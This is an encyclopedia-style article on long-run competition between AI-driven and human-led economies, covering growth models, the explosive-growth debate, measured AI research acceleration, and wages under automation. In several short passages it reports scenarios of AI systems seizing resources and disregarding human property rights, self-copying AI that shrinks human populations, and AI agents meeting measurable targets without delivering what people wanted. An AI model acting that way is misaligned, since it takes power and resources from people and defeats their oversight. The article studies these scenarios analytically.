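# Long-run economic competition between AI-driven and human-led economies

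## What the two kinds of economy are and how competition between them is measured

Long-run competition between AI-driven and human-led economies is about who holds the world's output and wealth once some economies, firms or owners have switched to automated labour and machine decisions and others have not. Here, an AI-driven economy is one in which AI and robots do most of the work and make most operating decisions, whoever owns them. In a human-led economy, people still do essential work or make the decisions that set its pace, even if they use AI as a tool.

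In an AI-driven economy, machines run the mines, chip plants and building sites, and build more machines. A human-led economy keeps people in those jobs, by choice or because it lacks the machines. If two neighbouring countries differ in this way and the AI-driven one grows much faster for fifty years, does the other still make up a significant share of the world economy? Are its people poorer than they were, or only poorer than their neighbours? How does the answer change if they own shares in the robot factories across the border?

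### Three senses of "human-led"

People can lead an economy by doing its work, making its decisions or owning its capital. At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, these roles are split between people and AI. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna picks the products and sets the prices, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes it as in effect the shop's chief executive. Luna also hired two full-time workers to handle the shop floor, though Fortune (2026) reported that their formal employer is Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, which guarantees their pay.

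People do the shop's physical work and own the business, while an AI runs it, with some trouble over staff schedules and oversized orders. Under the definitions above, the shop is still human-led because it could not open without its two workers. If robots replaced them, it would be AI-driven, though the same human owners would still take the profit or loss. A robot plant under human managers is the reverse case, since humans make the decisions but do hardly any of the work.

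Ownership is the sense people most easily overlook, since today every machine belongs to some person, firm or state. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) considers what happens if AI systems come to manage and keep the proceeds of their own work. In the paper's accounts, AI-owned capital behaves exactly like foreign-owned capital. It produces output inside the country, but the income goes elsewhere, and residents' incomes are the same whether it goes to another country or to a machine.

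### Output, capital and who earns from them

The usual measure of an economy's size is its output, or gross domestic product. In the interview *Phil Trammell on economic growth under transformative AI*, the economist Philip Trammell describes it as the number of haircuts sold in a year times the price of a haircut, plus the same calculation for every other final good and service. In a barber shop, labour is the barber's working time. Capital is everything productive besides labour, such as the chair and the scissors, an example from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel.

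A production function, Y = F(K, L), gives the output Y that a stock of capital K and a quantity of labour L can produce. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) make the standard assumptions that doubling both inputs doubles output and that each input is paid its marginal product, which is the output one more unit of it would add. If a firm paid less, a rival would offer more. Under these assumptions, the payments add up to total output. The fraction paid for labour is the labour share, and the fraction paid to owners of capital is the capital share.

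According to Trammell, the capital share in developed countries has historically ranged from 20 to 40 percent. American workers' share of output has been falling. *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that compensation made up 52.7 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest level in a series that goes back to 1947. The series covers only nonfarm businesses, so it is not exactly comparable with Trammell's range. The labour share is worth watching, but it does not separate the effect of AI from other causes. It is also far above zero, the level most models predict after full automation, when machines can do every task needed for production and labour no longer limits output.

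Three rates govern how capital builds up. The saving rate is the part of output that goes into new capital instead of consumption. The interest rate is the yearly real return on invested capital. If a machine costs $100 and earns its owner $5 a year after wear and inflation, the interest rate is 5 percent. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a person or institution values later benefits less merely because they are later. At a discount rate of 2 percent, a benefit ten years away counts for about 82 percent as much as the same benefit now, and at 10 percent, about 37 percent. A patient actor has a low discount rate and so tends to save more at any given interest rate, which matters a good deal for who ends up with the capital.

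The relation between capital and labour matters more than any of the rates. Capital and labour are gross complements if accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income, and gross substitutes if it raises that share. Trammell illustrates complements with hammers and hands. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so accumulating hammers lowers their price and makes hands more valuable. A robot that can do a worker's whole job doesn't need a worker to operate it, so the thousandth robot can be about as useful as the first.

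A standard formula makes the difference visible. Leave technology aside and let

Y = (K^ρ + L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. Below zero they are gross complements; between zero and one they are gross substitutes. Now hold labour at 1 and raise capital from 1 to 100.

- With ρ = −1, output rises from 0.5 to 0.99 and can never pass 1, however many machines arrive. The capital share drops from 50 percent to about 1 percent. Capital owners as a group earn less in total than before they accumulated anything, and labour income nearly quadruples.
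- With ρ = ½, output rises from 4 to 121. The capital share climbs from 50 to 91 percent. Labour's income still goes up, from 2 to 11, while its share shrinks to a eleventh of the whole.

The second case is arithmetic, not a forecast, but it shows that the same group can earn five times as much and matter far less, which is the main complication of the subject.

Most economists think the first case describes the present. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) treats capital and labour as at least weakly gross complements today, and Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which found that, at least in the United States, capital is not highly substitutable for labour. Thomas Piketty is a well-known dissenter. He argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that capital has replaced labour easily enough for centuries to keep raising capital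 owners' share of income. Trammell thinks Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about a future with capable robots. If so, the historical record is a poor guide to what follows automation, because automation would remove the limit on substitution that kept income shares stable.

### A worked example of shares

Suppose a human-led economy starts with 95 percent of world output and grows 2 percent a year, while an AI-driven one starts with 5 percent and grows 20 percent a year. The 2 percent rate is close to the growth of output per person in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution. The 20 percent rate is an illustrative assumption. If growth is continuous and initial world output is 100, then after t years the human-led economy produces 95·e^(0.02t) and the AI-driven economy produces 5·e^(0.20t).

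| Year | Human-led output | AI-driven output | Human-led share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 116 | 37 | 76% |
| 20 | 142 | 273 | 34% |
| 30 | 173 | 2,017 | 7.9% |
| 40 | 211 | 14,905 | 1.4% |

The two economies are the same size when e^(0.18t) = 95/5, which gives t = ln 19 / 0.18, or a little over 16 years. The shift seems small in the first decade, and the human-led economy still has three quarters of the world's output in year 10. By year 30 it has less than a twelfth.

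The AI-driven economy's initial share of output has surprisingly little effect on when it catches up with the human-led economy. If it began with 1 percent of output instead of 5, it would catch up after about 25 years instead of 16. Halving the gap between the growth rates has a larger effect. At 11 percent growth against 2, the two economies would draw level only after almost 33 years. The outcome therefore depends on how large the gap is and how long it lasts. Forty years of 20 percent growth is a strong assumption, since it would make the economy almost three thousand times larger. Growth models are needed to assess whether machines could grow an economy that fast, and for how long.

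The table also adds the two economies together as if they made the same good at the same price. Actual shares depend on prices, which tend to fall as goods become abundant. Trammell and Korinek give the example of food, on which people spent larger shares of their incomes when it was much scarcer. If an AI-driven economy produces huge amounts of goods that people want only so much of, its share by value could grow more slowly than its share by volume.

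### Relative decline, absolute decline and loss of control

In year 40 of the example, the human-led economy produces only a tiny share of the world's output, although its own output has more than doubled. This is relative decline, meaning a falling share of the world's output or wealth. It need not lower anyone's standard of living. Trammell and Korinek point to horses and sailboats, which do a far smaller share of the world's tasks than they did before the motor, although total real spending on them has never approached zero. A small share can still be a disadvantage in anything that depends on relative size, such as bidding for land or paying for an army.

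Output is also counted where things are made, regardless of who gets the income. If the people of the human-led economy owned a tenth of the AI-driven one, their share of its output in year 40 would be about 1,490, seven times what they produced at home.

Absolute decline means that people produce or consume less than before or, at the extreme, that there are fewer people. Relative decline can lead to absolute decline. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a world where some AI systems spend part of their resources on services to people and others spend everything on copying themselves, which harms people. The effect of AI on people, good or bad, grows with the number of AI systems relative to the number of humans. Competition among the systems may preserve some helpful behaviour, but too little to keep the human population from shrinking as the AI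 systems multiply. The result depends on whether the AI systems can recover from breakdowns without human help. If they can't, a shrinking human population also weakens the AI population, and under the model's assumptions this stops AI from driving human numbers to zero. Because the paper assumes how AI affects human population growth, its model can show how relative decline might become absolute but not how likely that is.

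People can also lose control, which means they no longer decide how resources are used or cannot keep what they formally own. This can happen while every measure of output is rising. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the term "Hollow Economy" for a state in which measured activity is explosive but humans have little control, and AI agents meet the targets people can measure without delivering what people wanted.

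Growiec and colleagues describe three stages. In the first, a dual economy, AI systems own capital but respect human property. People keep what they have, but the human economy stagnates by comparison and its share of capital tends towards zero. In the second, the two economies may come into conflict over energy, land or minerals because they share one finite planet. In the third, a sufficiently capable AI might disregard human property rights altogether, and human incomes would be whatever it chose to leave. The move from the first stage to the last is political and military as much as economic, so growth rates alone are not enough to predict whether it will happen.

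### Where the question comes from

Growth theory supplies most of the tools. In 1957, Nicholas Kaldor described two regularities of industrial economies. Output per person grows at a roughly constant rate, and labour receives a roughly constant share of income. Economists have built their growth models around these regularities ever since. Growth theorists became interested in AI because it might break both. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats AI as the automation of a growing number of tasks.

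*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) is an older source for the idea that competition selects among economic actors, whatever they intend. Armen Alchian was an American economist whose work on military systems at the RAND Corporation, historians argue in *One analogy can hide another* (2009), had convinced him of the importance of uncertainty. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where travellers will still be moving, though none of them planned it. Similarly, firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their motives. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody loafs.

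This argument suggests that machine-run firms could take over markets without anyone wanting them to. But Alchian's test for survival is a positive profit, not the highest possible growth, and a country does not close down when a neighbour outgrows it, so the human-led economy in the table continues to exist even though it falls behind.

*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes two modes of growth. In the familiar slow mode, human discount rates limit the returns on investment; in the fast mode, the limit is the world's wealth. Hanson announced a formal model of machine labour that September. In a later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines take over human jobs as computers get cheaper. With what he regards as conservative numbers, the growth of world output jumps from 4.3 to 45 percent a year. Wages fall along with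 the price of computers, possibly below what a person needs to live on, but income per person can still rise rapidly if people keep a constant fraction of the capital.

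## How automation could raise the growth rate, and what could hold it back

An economy that grows 20 percent a year, like the AI-driven one in the earlier example, doubles in about four years. At the 2 percent usual in rich countries, doubling takes 35. In growth theory, automation could raise growth this much if machines took over production, so that a shortage of workers no longer limited output, and then research, so that a shortage of researchers no longer limited invention. Economists disagree mostly about the tasks that would not be automated, and how much a few of them could slow down everything else.

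### From diminishing returns to Y = AK

Suppose a country doubles its machines and buildings but keeps the same workforce. A common textbook formula for output is

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α),

where A is the level of technology and α is capital's share of income. If α is one-third, doubling capital raises output by only 26 percent, because the same workers have to spread themselves over twice as many machines. The return on each machine falls by about 37 percent, while machines wear out as fast as before. If the country invests 20 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, its capital stops growing once it is worth four years of output. Replacements then use up all the investment, and output per worker can rise only if technology improves.

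Partial automation raises growth somewhat. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* starts from a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira in which every newly automated task raises α, capital's share of income. Output per worker grows at g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of technology. If g is 1 percent, output per worker grows by 1.5 percent when α is one-third, 2 percent when it is one-half and 10 percent when it is nine-tenths. But automation has gone on for 150 years, and for most of the twentieth century neither growth nor capital's share rose as the model predicts.

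Under full automation labour drops out, and output becomes Y = AK, where A is now the yearly output of one unit of capital. Owners invest a fraction s of output and lose a fraction δ of their capital to wear, so capital and output both grow at the rate sA − δ. Twice as many machines make twice as much, including twice as many new machines, and growth doesn't slow as they pile up. With δ at 5 percent:

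| Output per unit of capital (A) | Saving rate (s) | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 15% |
| 1 | 20% | 15% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% |

The first row uses the starting values from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which models the American economy with capital worth 2.5 years of output and a fifth of output invested. At those values, growth would be an ordinary 3 percent a year even if machines did all the work. For growth to reach 20 percent, each machine would have to produce output worth its own cost every year, and its owner would have to reinvest a quarter of that output. Full automation removes the limit on growth through investment, but the growth rate still depends on how cheaply machines can make more machines and how much their owners save.

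Better technology also has a larger effect than it used to, because it now raises the growth rate itself. If A rises by 2 percent a year, the growth rate of the economy in the first row starts at 5 percent, reaches 13 percent after 35 years and 29 percent after 70. This is superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

### When machines also do the research

So far technology has improved at a steady pace from outside the model. If machines do research, the pace depends on how many of them there are. A simple idea-production equation, with human research effort held constant and left out, is

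Ȧ = K^β·A^φ,

where Ȧ is the yearly improvement in technology and β is the fraction of research tasks that machines perform. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. At zero, the same effort brings the same improvement however much people already know. Above zero, knowledge helps to find further knowledge. Below zero, ideas get harder to find because somebody has already made the easy discoveries.

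In the simplest case, research machines grow in proportion to technology, A, so that Ȧ = A^(1+φ). If φ = ½ and growth starts at 2 percent a year, it reaches 4 percent after 50 years, 8 percent after 75 and 20 percent after 90, and technology in the equation becomes infinite in year 100. The equation must stop describing a physical economy by then, though growth could be very fast beforehand.

Combining this equation with the textbook formula for output gives a condition for such an explosion:

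β / [(1 − α)(1 − φ)] > 1.

Doubling the machines in research eventually multiplies technology by 2^(β/(1−φ)). Better technology raises output, some of which buys more machines, and this loop multiplies the exponent by 1/(1−α). If the resulting exponent is above 1, each doubling of machines generates enough output to fund more than another doubling, so growth becomes self-reinforcing.

This condition is harder to meet if people, rather than machines, make the goods. If machines do all the research and people do all the production, φ has to be above zero, and the evidence suggests it is below. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, relies on an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that American research productivity halves every 13 years. Jones and Tonetti use the Bloom team's work to derive a φ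 of −2. At that value, with machines doing all the research, explosive growth requires α above two-thirds. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in a 2023 paper that FAI criticises, find almost the same threshold, 0.68. Explosive growth is therefore possible even if ideas get harder to find quite quickly, provided machines also do most of the production.

### Weak links

All this assumes that plentiful machines can make up for scarce labour. If tasks are gross complements, machines can't do so, and the condition becomes much stricter because they have to perform every task. Charles Jones, who co-wrote both models above, calls the tasks machines don't perform weak links, much as missing tyres make a car unusable however good its engine is.

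Jones and Tonetti work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a fraction c of GDP while everything else stays as it is. Output rises by the factor

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily tasks can replace each other. A σ of ½ corresponds to ρ = −1 in the earlier example with capital and labour. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so at σ = ½ infinite software would make the country 2 percent richer. If AI did the same for cognitive work worth a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, the value the two economists use in their simulations. At σ = ½ it would rise by 50 percent, and at σ = ¾ it would more than triple. The conclusion is sensitive to a number that economists estimate from an economy without such machines.

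The history of computing is a good precedent for the pessimistic reading. Computers became about 10^11 times faster between the Second World War and 2016, as *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* points out, but economic growth did not accelerate. Power plants improved only modestly over the same period, and thermodynamics limits how much further they can improve. In a simulation from the paper, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. They eventually do nearly everything, yet growth settles at a steady rate and labour still earns about two-thirds of income, because the goods machines make become so cheap.

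To estimate how strong this effect will be, Jones and Tonetti first measure how much automation contributed to past growth. They calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth between then and 2023. The gain comes from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve at a given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find when tasks were automated, a step they call heroic.

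They then run the model forward, with automation and research reinforcing each other. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above trend. In the central version of this case, growth takes centuries to approach 19 percent, close to the rate assumed in the earlier example. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

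If people permanently keep 3 percent of tasks, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model eventually settles at the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they put at half a percent a year. The reason people still do the tasks doesn't matter. A country that kept human teachers, nurses or judges out of preference would face the same limit as one whose robots weren't good enough, unless it could buy the scarce services elsewhere or people changed what they wanted. Before the limit starts to bind, the country looks just like one on its way to full automation, and in the slow simulation the two paths are indistinguishable for 75 years.

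### Research, construction and rules

Even an economy without human tasks could run into other bottlenecks, including research itself. Research has become harder partly because scientists need longer to learn what is already known, and partly because the easy discoveries are gone. An AI that can absorb far more of the literature may escape the first problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* concludes that AI may help in this way but wouldn't change what is left to discover.

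Physical work can also hold back growth. The same paper considers an AI that keeps improving its own intelligence. If output also needs physical tasks, greater skill at cognitive tasks adds little directly, for the same reason that infinite software adds only 2 percent. The AI has to find ways to make mines, factories and power stations more productive, and natural laws may limit how productive they can be.

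Construction also takes time, but the AK model assumes that investment becomes productive capital at once. At 30 percent growth, the economy would almost triple in size during the four years it might take to build a power station. Planners could order more in advance, but they would have to bet on growth that hadn't happened yet. Permits and safety rules add to the delay, and FAI doubts that present institutions could survive even a fraction of the pace of explosive growth.

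Fast progress can also weaken the incentive for the human research it still depends on. An appendix to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* models each innovation as having one step that machines can do and one that needs human researchers. As the machine step speeds up, the next product displaces each new one sooner, so the human step earns less profit. In the limit, nobody pays for the human step, and growth tapers off. The problem disappears if machines can do both steps.

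### The dispute over explosive growth

In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defines explosive growth as 30 percent a year, which doubles the world economy every two to three years. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same definition. Both argue mainly that more people have more ideas, and that although a richer society doesn't automatically have more people, it can use its output to buy more AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu think this makes explosive growth "hard to avoid" in standard models, even on assumptions they regard as highly conservative. Trammell and Korinek, in their review of the literature, also treat it as a real possibility.

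FAI objects that the result comes from the assumptions. If output rises even slightly less than in proportion to capital, diminishing returns set in again and the pure AK model no longer produces endless growth. Erdil and Besiroglu answer by pointing to the threshold of 0.68, since better technology can make up for the missing returns. FAI replies that the measured returns to research will not hold when the number of researchers grows explosively. It compares AI workers to migrants in Qatar, whose work is worth little at the margin because there are so many of them. The point about research is serious, since the returns were measured while research effort grew by a few percent a year. The comparison with Qatar is weaker, because migrants add labour to a fairly fixed stock of everything else, whereas in the explosive models the workers and the machines they use increase together.

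Another objection is that demand could limit growth. A pizzeria can become very efficient, but people get tired of pizza, and ideas for making pizza don't necessarily help with hamburgers. FAI argues that if owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. This is a good reason to expect the price of any one product to fall, but it is less persuasive as a limit on total output, because people also buy factories, ships and weapons, and owners who want more robots add to the demand for them. The objection is still relevant to whether such growth would do anyone much good.

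The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Erdil and Besiroglu offer China's sustained growth of around 10 percent a year as a partial precedent, but China was catching up with techniques that already existed elsewhere. FAI also cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that American productivity has risen by roughly equal amounts each year, and so by shrinking percentages, with one break in 130 years, around 1930, after the spread of electricity. On this view, AI would bring another break, and growth would speed up, perhaps dramatically, before slowing again. The pattern is informative if AI resembles electricity, but less so if AI could replace workers altogether, which electricity never did.

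Critics of the weak-links model make a similar point. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, lists features the model lacks. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, whereas firms would presumably aim their research at whichever task was holding them up. It doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot improve itself faster than it improves farming. It has no digital workers who accumulate as investment does, and it fixes the difficulty of research at its historical level, although AI might change that. The objection about aimed research seems the most damaging, because firms can earn a great deal by solving a bottleneck. However, none of the critics has built an alternative model, and some bottlenecks can't be removed by spending more money.

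The Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts more of the framework but disputes the dates. The fastest scenario in a later version of the model has growth of 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he or she thinks automation will come earlier than Charles Jones assumes. By contrast, Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied the bottleneck argument to research and development in a 2025 paper and found that automating it might still have limited effects on growth. Research also consists of tasks, so even if AI designs drugs much faster, somebody still has to test them on patients.

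### What is happening inside the AI companies

AI research is the obvious place to look for the feedback loop because its tasks are mostly digital and AI companies use their own products. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for the loop at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in an 11-week study in 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, judged that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

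The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

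If the factor of two is right, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, researchers must have sped up by much more than that. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training uses that power. Researchers improve only the efficiency, so it has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding improvements takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or a factor of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's guess to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

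These numbers partly support both sides of the dispute. A tenfold increase in effective labour only doubles progress, as one would expect when a shortage of computing power for experiments is the bottleneck. But the bottleneck has slowed the feedback loop without stopping it, and METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. This industry is also one of the most favourable to automation, because a laboratory that can run its experiments on a computer has far fewer weak links than a hospital or a building firm.

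In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to these figures, leaving out one internal model, and found a sharp break in February 2026. OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year before the break and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

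AI assistance may not have caused the break. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research all at once, along with computing power it had not yet used. If so, the curve is steep because of this backlog and should flatten again once it is used up. Data from the next few models should show which explanation is better.

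Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader capability indices do not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. An earlier comparison, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found no acceleration in one of four capability measures, possibly because that measure's tasks allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

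### Output, and what people forecast

National statistics show a healthy economy but no explosion in growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. But single quarters are noisy, and the bureau's preliminary estimate had been 3.6 percent. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.4 percent and output 2.6 percent. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but almost exactly the average since 1947.

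Productivity rose 5 percent over the year in nonfinancial corporations but fell 0.1 percent in manufacturing. That is roughly what we would expect if AI were helping with office work but not yet with physical production, though one year of figures can't rule out other causes.

Weak links are the most natural explanation for the gap between the acceleration in AI laboratories and the economic statistics. The accelerating activity is a small part of GDP, and its customers can use only so much of it before something else limits them. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, although people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Timing probably matters as well. Anthropic's acceleration dates from about October 2025, and firms need time to reorganise their work around a new tool, which took decades with electricity.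 METR's estimate also rests largely on tasks with clear answers, which much paid work lacks. The statistics are therefore weak evidence against large effects later, but they do count against the idea that faster AI progress quickly and automatically raises output.

Forecasts differ so widely partly because AI researchers mostly predict capabilities, while economists mostly predict output. Cotra, for instance, calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year, but she doesn't give a GDP figure. Several economists expect little change for a long time even if AI keeps improving fast. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel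 that puts the figure at 0.7.

The table applies these forecasts to the earlier example. In this scenario, an AI-driven economy starts with 5 percent of world output, and the rest of the world grows 2 percent a year. Each growth rate continues indefinitely, though the forecast's author doesn't necessarily predict that.

| Forecast | Growth rate | Years until the AI-driven economy is the larger |
|---|---|---|
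| Acemoglu | under 2.1% | over 2,900 |
| Jones and Tonetti, AI like past automation, 2075 | 2.5% | 590 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2.7% | 420 |
| Jones and Tonetti, whole economy like computers, 2040 | 9.6% | 39 |
| Bayesian Investor, 2040 | at least 30% | under 11 |

On the lower forecasts, competition between the two kinds of economy would hardly be noticeable within a lifetime. On the higher ones, it would be over before a child born at the start reached middle age, and perhaps before that child finished school. Which forecasts are right depends mainly on whether machines can take over the last essential tasks, which current data can't show. The faster scenarios can be tested sooner. If the whole economy were following the path of the computer industry, growth would pass 6 percent by 2030, more than twice the rate at which American business output grew over the past year.

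## A human economy alongside an automated one

If the faster forecasts are right, machines could be doing all the work in one economy while people in another carry on much as before. The automated economy's growth doesn't by itself take anything from these people, since their farms and workshops can still make what they made before. Whether they are better or worse off depends on what the two economies sell each other and what they both need.

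### Why the human share tends to zero

Growiec and colleagues describe production with one function inside another. The outer function combines physical capital K, including chips and robots, with the instructions S that direct it:

Y = F(K, S).

K and S are gross complements, because a robot without instructions does nothing, and neither do instructions without a robot. The inner function makes the instructions out of human thinking H and AI software:

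S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω).

Here β is the weight on human thinking, and ω describes how easily AI can replace it, as ρ did earlier for capital and labour. AI is a tool that needs a person to use it if ω is below zero, but can do every essential task alone if ω is above zero.

Suppose β is ½ and human thinking stays at 1 while AI rises from 1 to 1,000. If ω is −1, the supply of instructions barely doubles, and people earn 99.9 percent of what producers pay for instructions. If ω is ½, the supply rises to 266 and people earn 3 percent. Their income in the second case is still about sixteen times what it was before AI grew, provided hardware grows in proportion to the supply of instructions.

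Hardware may not keep pace with software, which firms can copy onto any chip that will run it. Physical capital would then become the bottleneck, and in the limit its owners would receive all the income, while the shares going to AI software and human thinking would fall to zero. A company that owned an excellent model but no chips or robots would do badly unless it could keep rivals from copying the model and charge for its use.

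In the dual economy described earlier, AI systems reinvest what they earn and accumulate capital faster than people do, so people's share of it tends to zero. Growiec and colleagues call the loss of all the gains from faster growth a "first-order inconvenience". They expect inequality among people to rise at first and then ease, because people in the stagnant human economy would again depend on their own work.

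The human economy's output depends on its own workers and capital, and neither has to shrink because the automated economy's capital grows. But the framework leaves markets and preferences unspecified by design, so it can't be used to determine whether the two economies would trade or who would gain.

### What people could sell

Suppose a person can bake 10 loaves or make 5 chairs in a day, and a robot can bake 1,000 loaves or make 50 chairs. The robot is better at both, but it gives up 20 loaves for each chair it makes, while the person gives up only 2. If there are enough robots to make both goods, a chair sells for 20 loaves. The person can therefore make 5 chairs a day and trade them for 100 loaves, instead of baking 10.

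People can gain from trading with robots through comparative advantage, unless robots are better than people at every task by the same proportion. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell compares people to Italians, whose wages are higher because they can trade with other countries, although the rest of the world together earns far more. Trade with robots can raise a chair-maker's wage tenfold and still leave the human share of output negligible, because there may be a million robots for every person.

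### Wages below the cost of living

A chair-maker who produces a tenth as many chairs as a robot can earn only a tenth of what it costs to rent the robot. More generally, Growiec and colleagues state that workers whose jobs machines can fully automate will earn what it costs a machine to do the same tasks. As robots get cheaper, these workers' wages fall. This doesn't hurt them if prices fall equally fast, but the price of bread may fall more slowly, because producing it also takes land and cheaper robots don't create more land.

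Suppose the land for each loaf costs 50 cents, chairs need no land, and the rent on a robot falls from $1,000 a day to $10.

| | Robot costs $1,000 a day | Robot costs $10 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Person's daily wage | $100 | $1 |
| Price of a loaf | $1.50 | $0.51 |
| Loaves the wage buys | 67 | 2 |

The chair-maker is close to starving even though bread is cheaper than ever. Someone who owns enough land to bake 10 loaves a day alone can instead rent it out for $5, which together with the wage buys almost 12 loaves. Comparative advantage only guarantees that by trading, people can do at least as well as they could in isolation with what they own, and a person without land could never have baked bread in isolation.

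The land might also become more expensive, since an automated economy could use it for solar panels or factories. *Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects* (2025) models the general case by adding to capital and labour a third input whose supply hardly responds to its price. When this input is plentiful, the economy behaves like an ordinary one with only the other two. As it becomes scarce, it limits output and takes a growing share of national income. The paper interprets the input in several ways, and land and energy fit the description well.

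Technology can also relieve such scarcity. Trammell points out that farmers have found ways to grow food using less and less land, and an automated economy could presumably find more. Wages might then neither soar nor collapse. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model in which growth becomes explosive while wages stagnate in the long run. That would be relative decline without absolute decline, although wages would have to start high enough to live on.

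### Fitting people into automated production

In the chair example, a person can work alone and sell the result, but much modern production is a chain of steps in which one bad step can ruin everything. Economists describe such production with the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas traces the model to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer and gives the example of a drummer who is only mostly on the beat.

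*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. At present this often protects workers. If a machine takes over nine of a worker's ten tasks and does them well, the worker can spend the whole day on the tenth, which becomes more valuable because the value of the other nine depends on it. Labour income can therefore rise under partial automation. Common measures of a job's exposure to AI miss this effect because they add up the tasks AI could do. Firms may also automate several tasks at once, even if the technology improves smoothly, so a job could look safe for years and then change abruptly.

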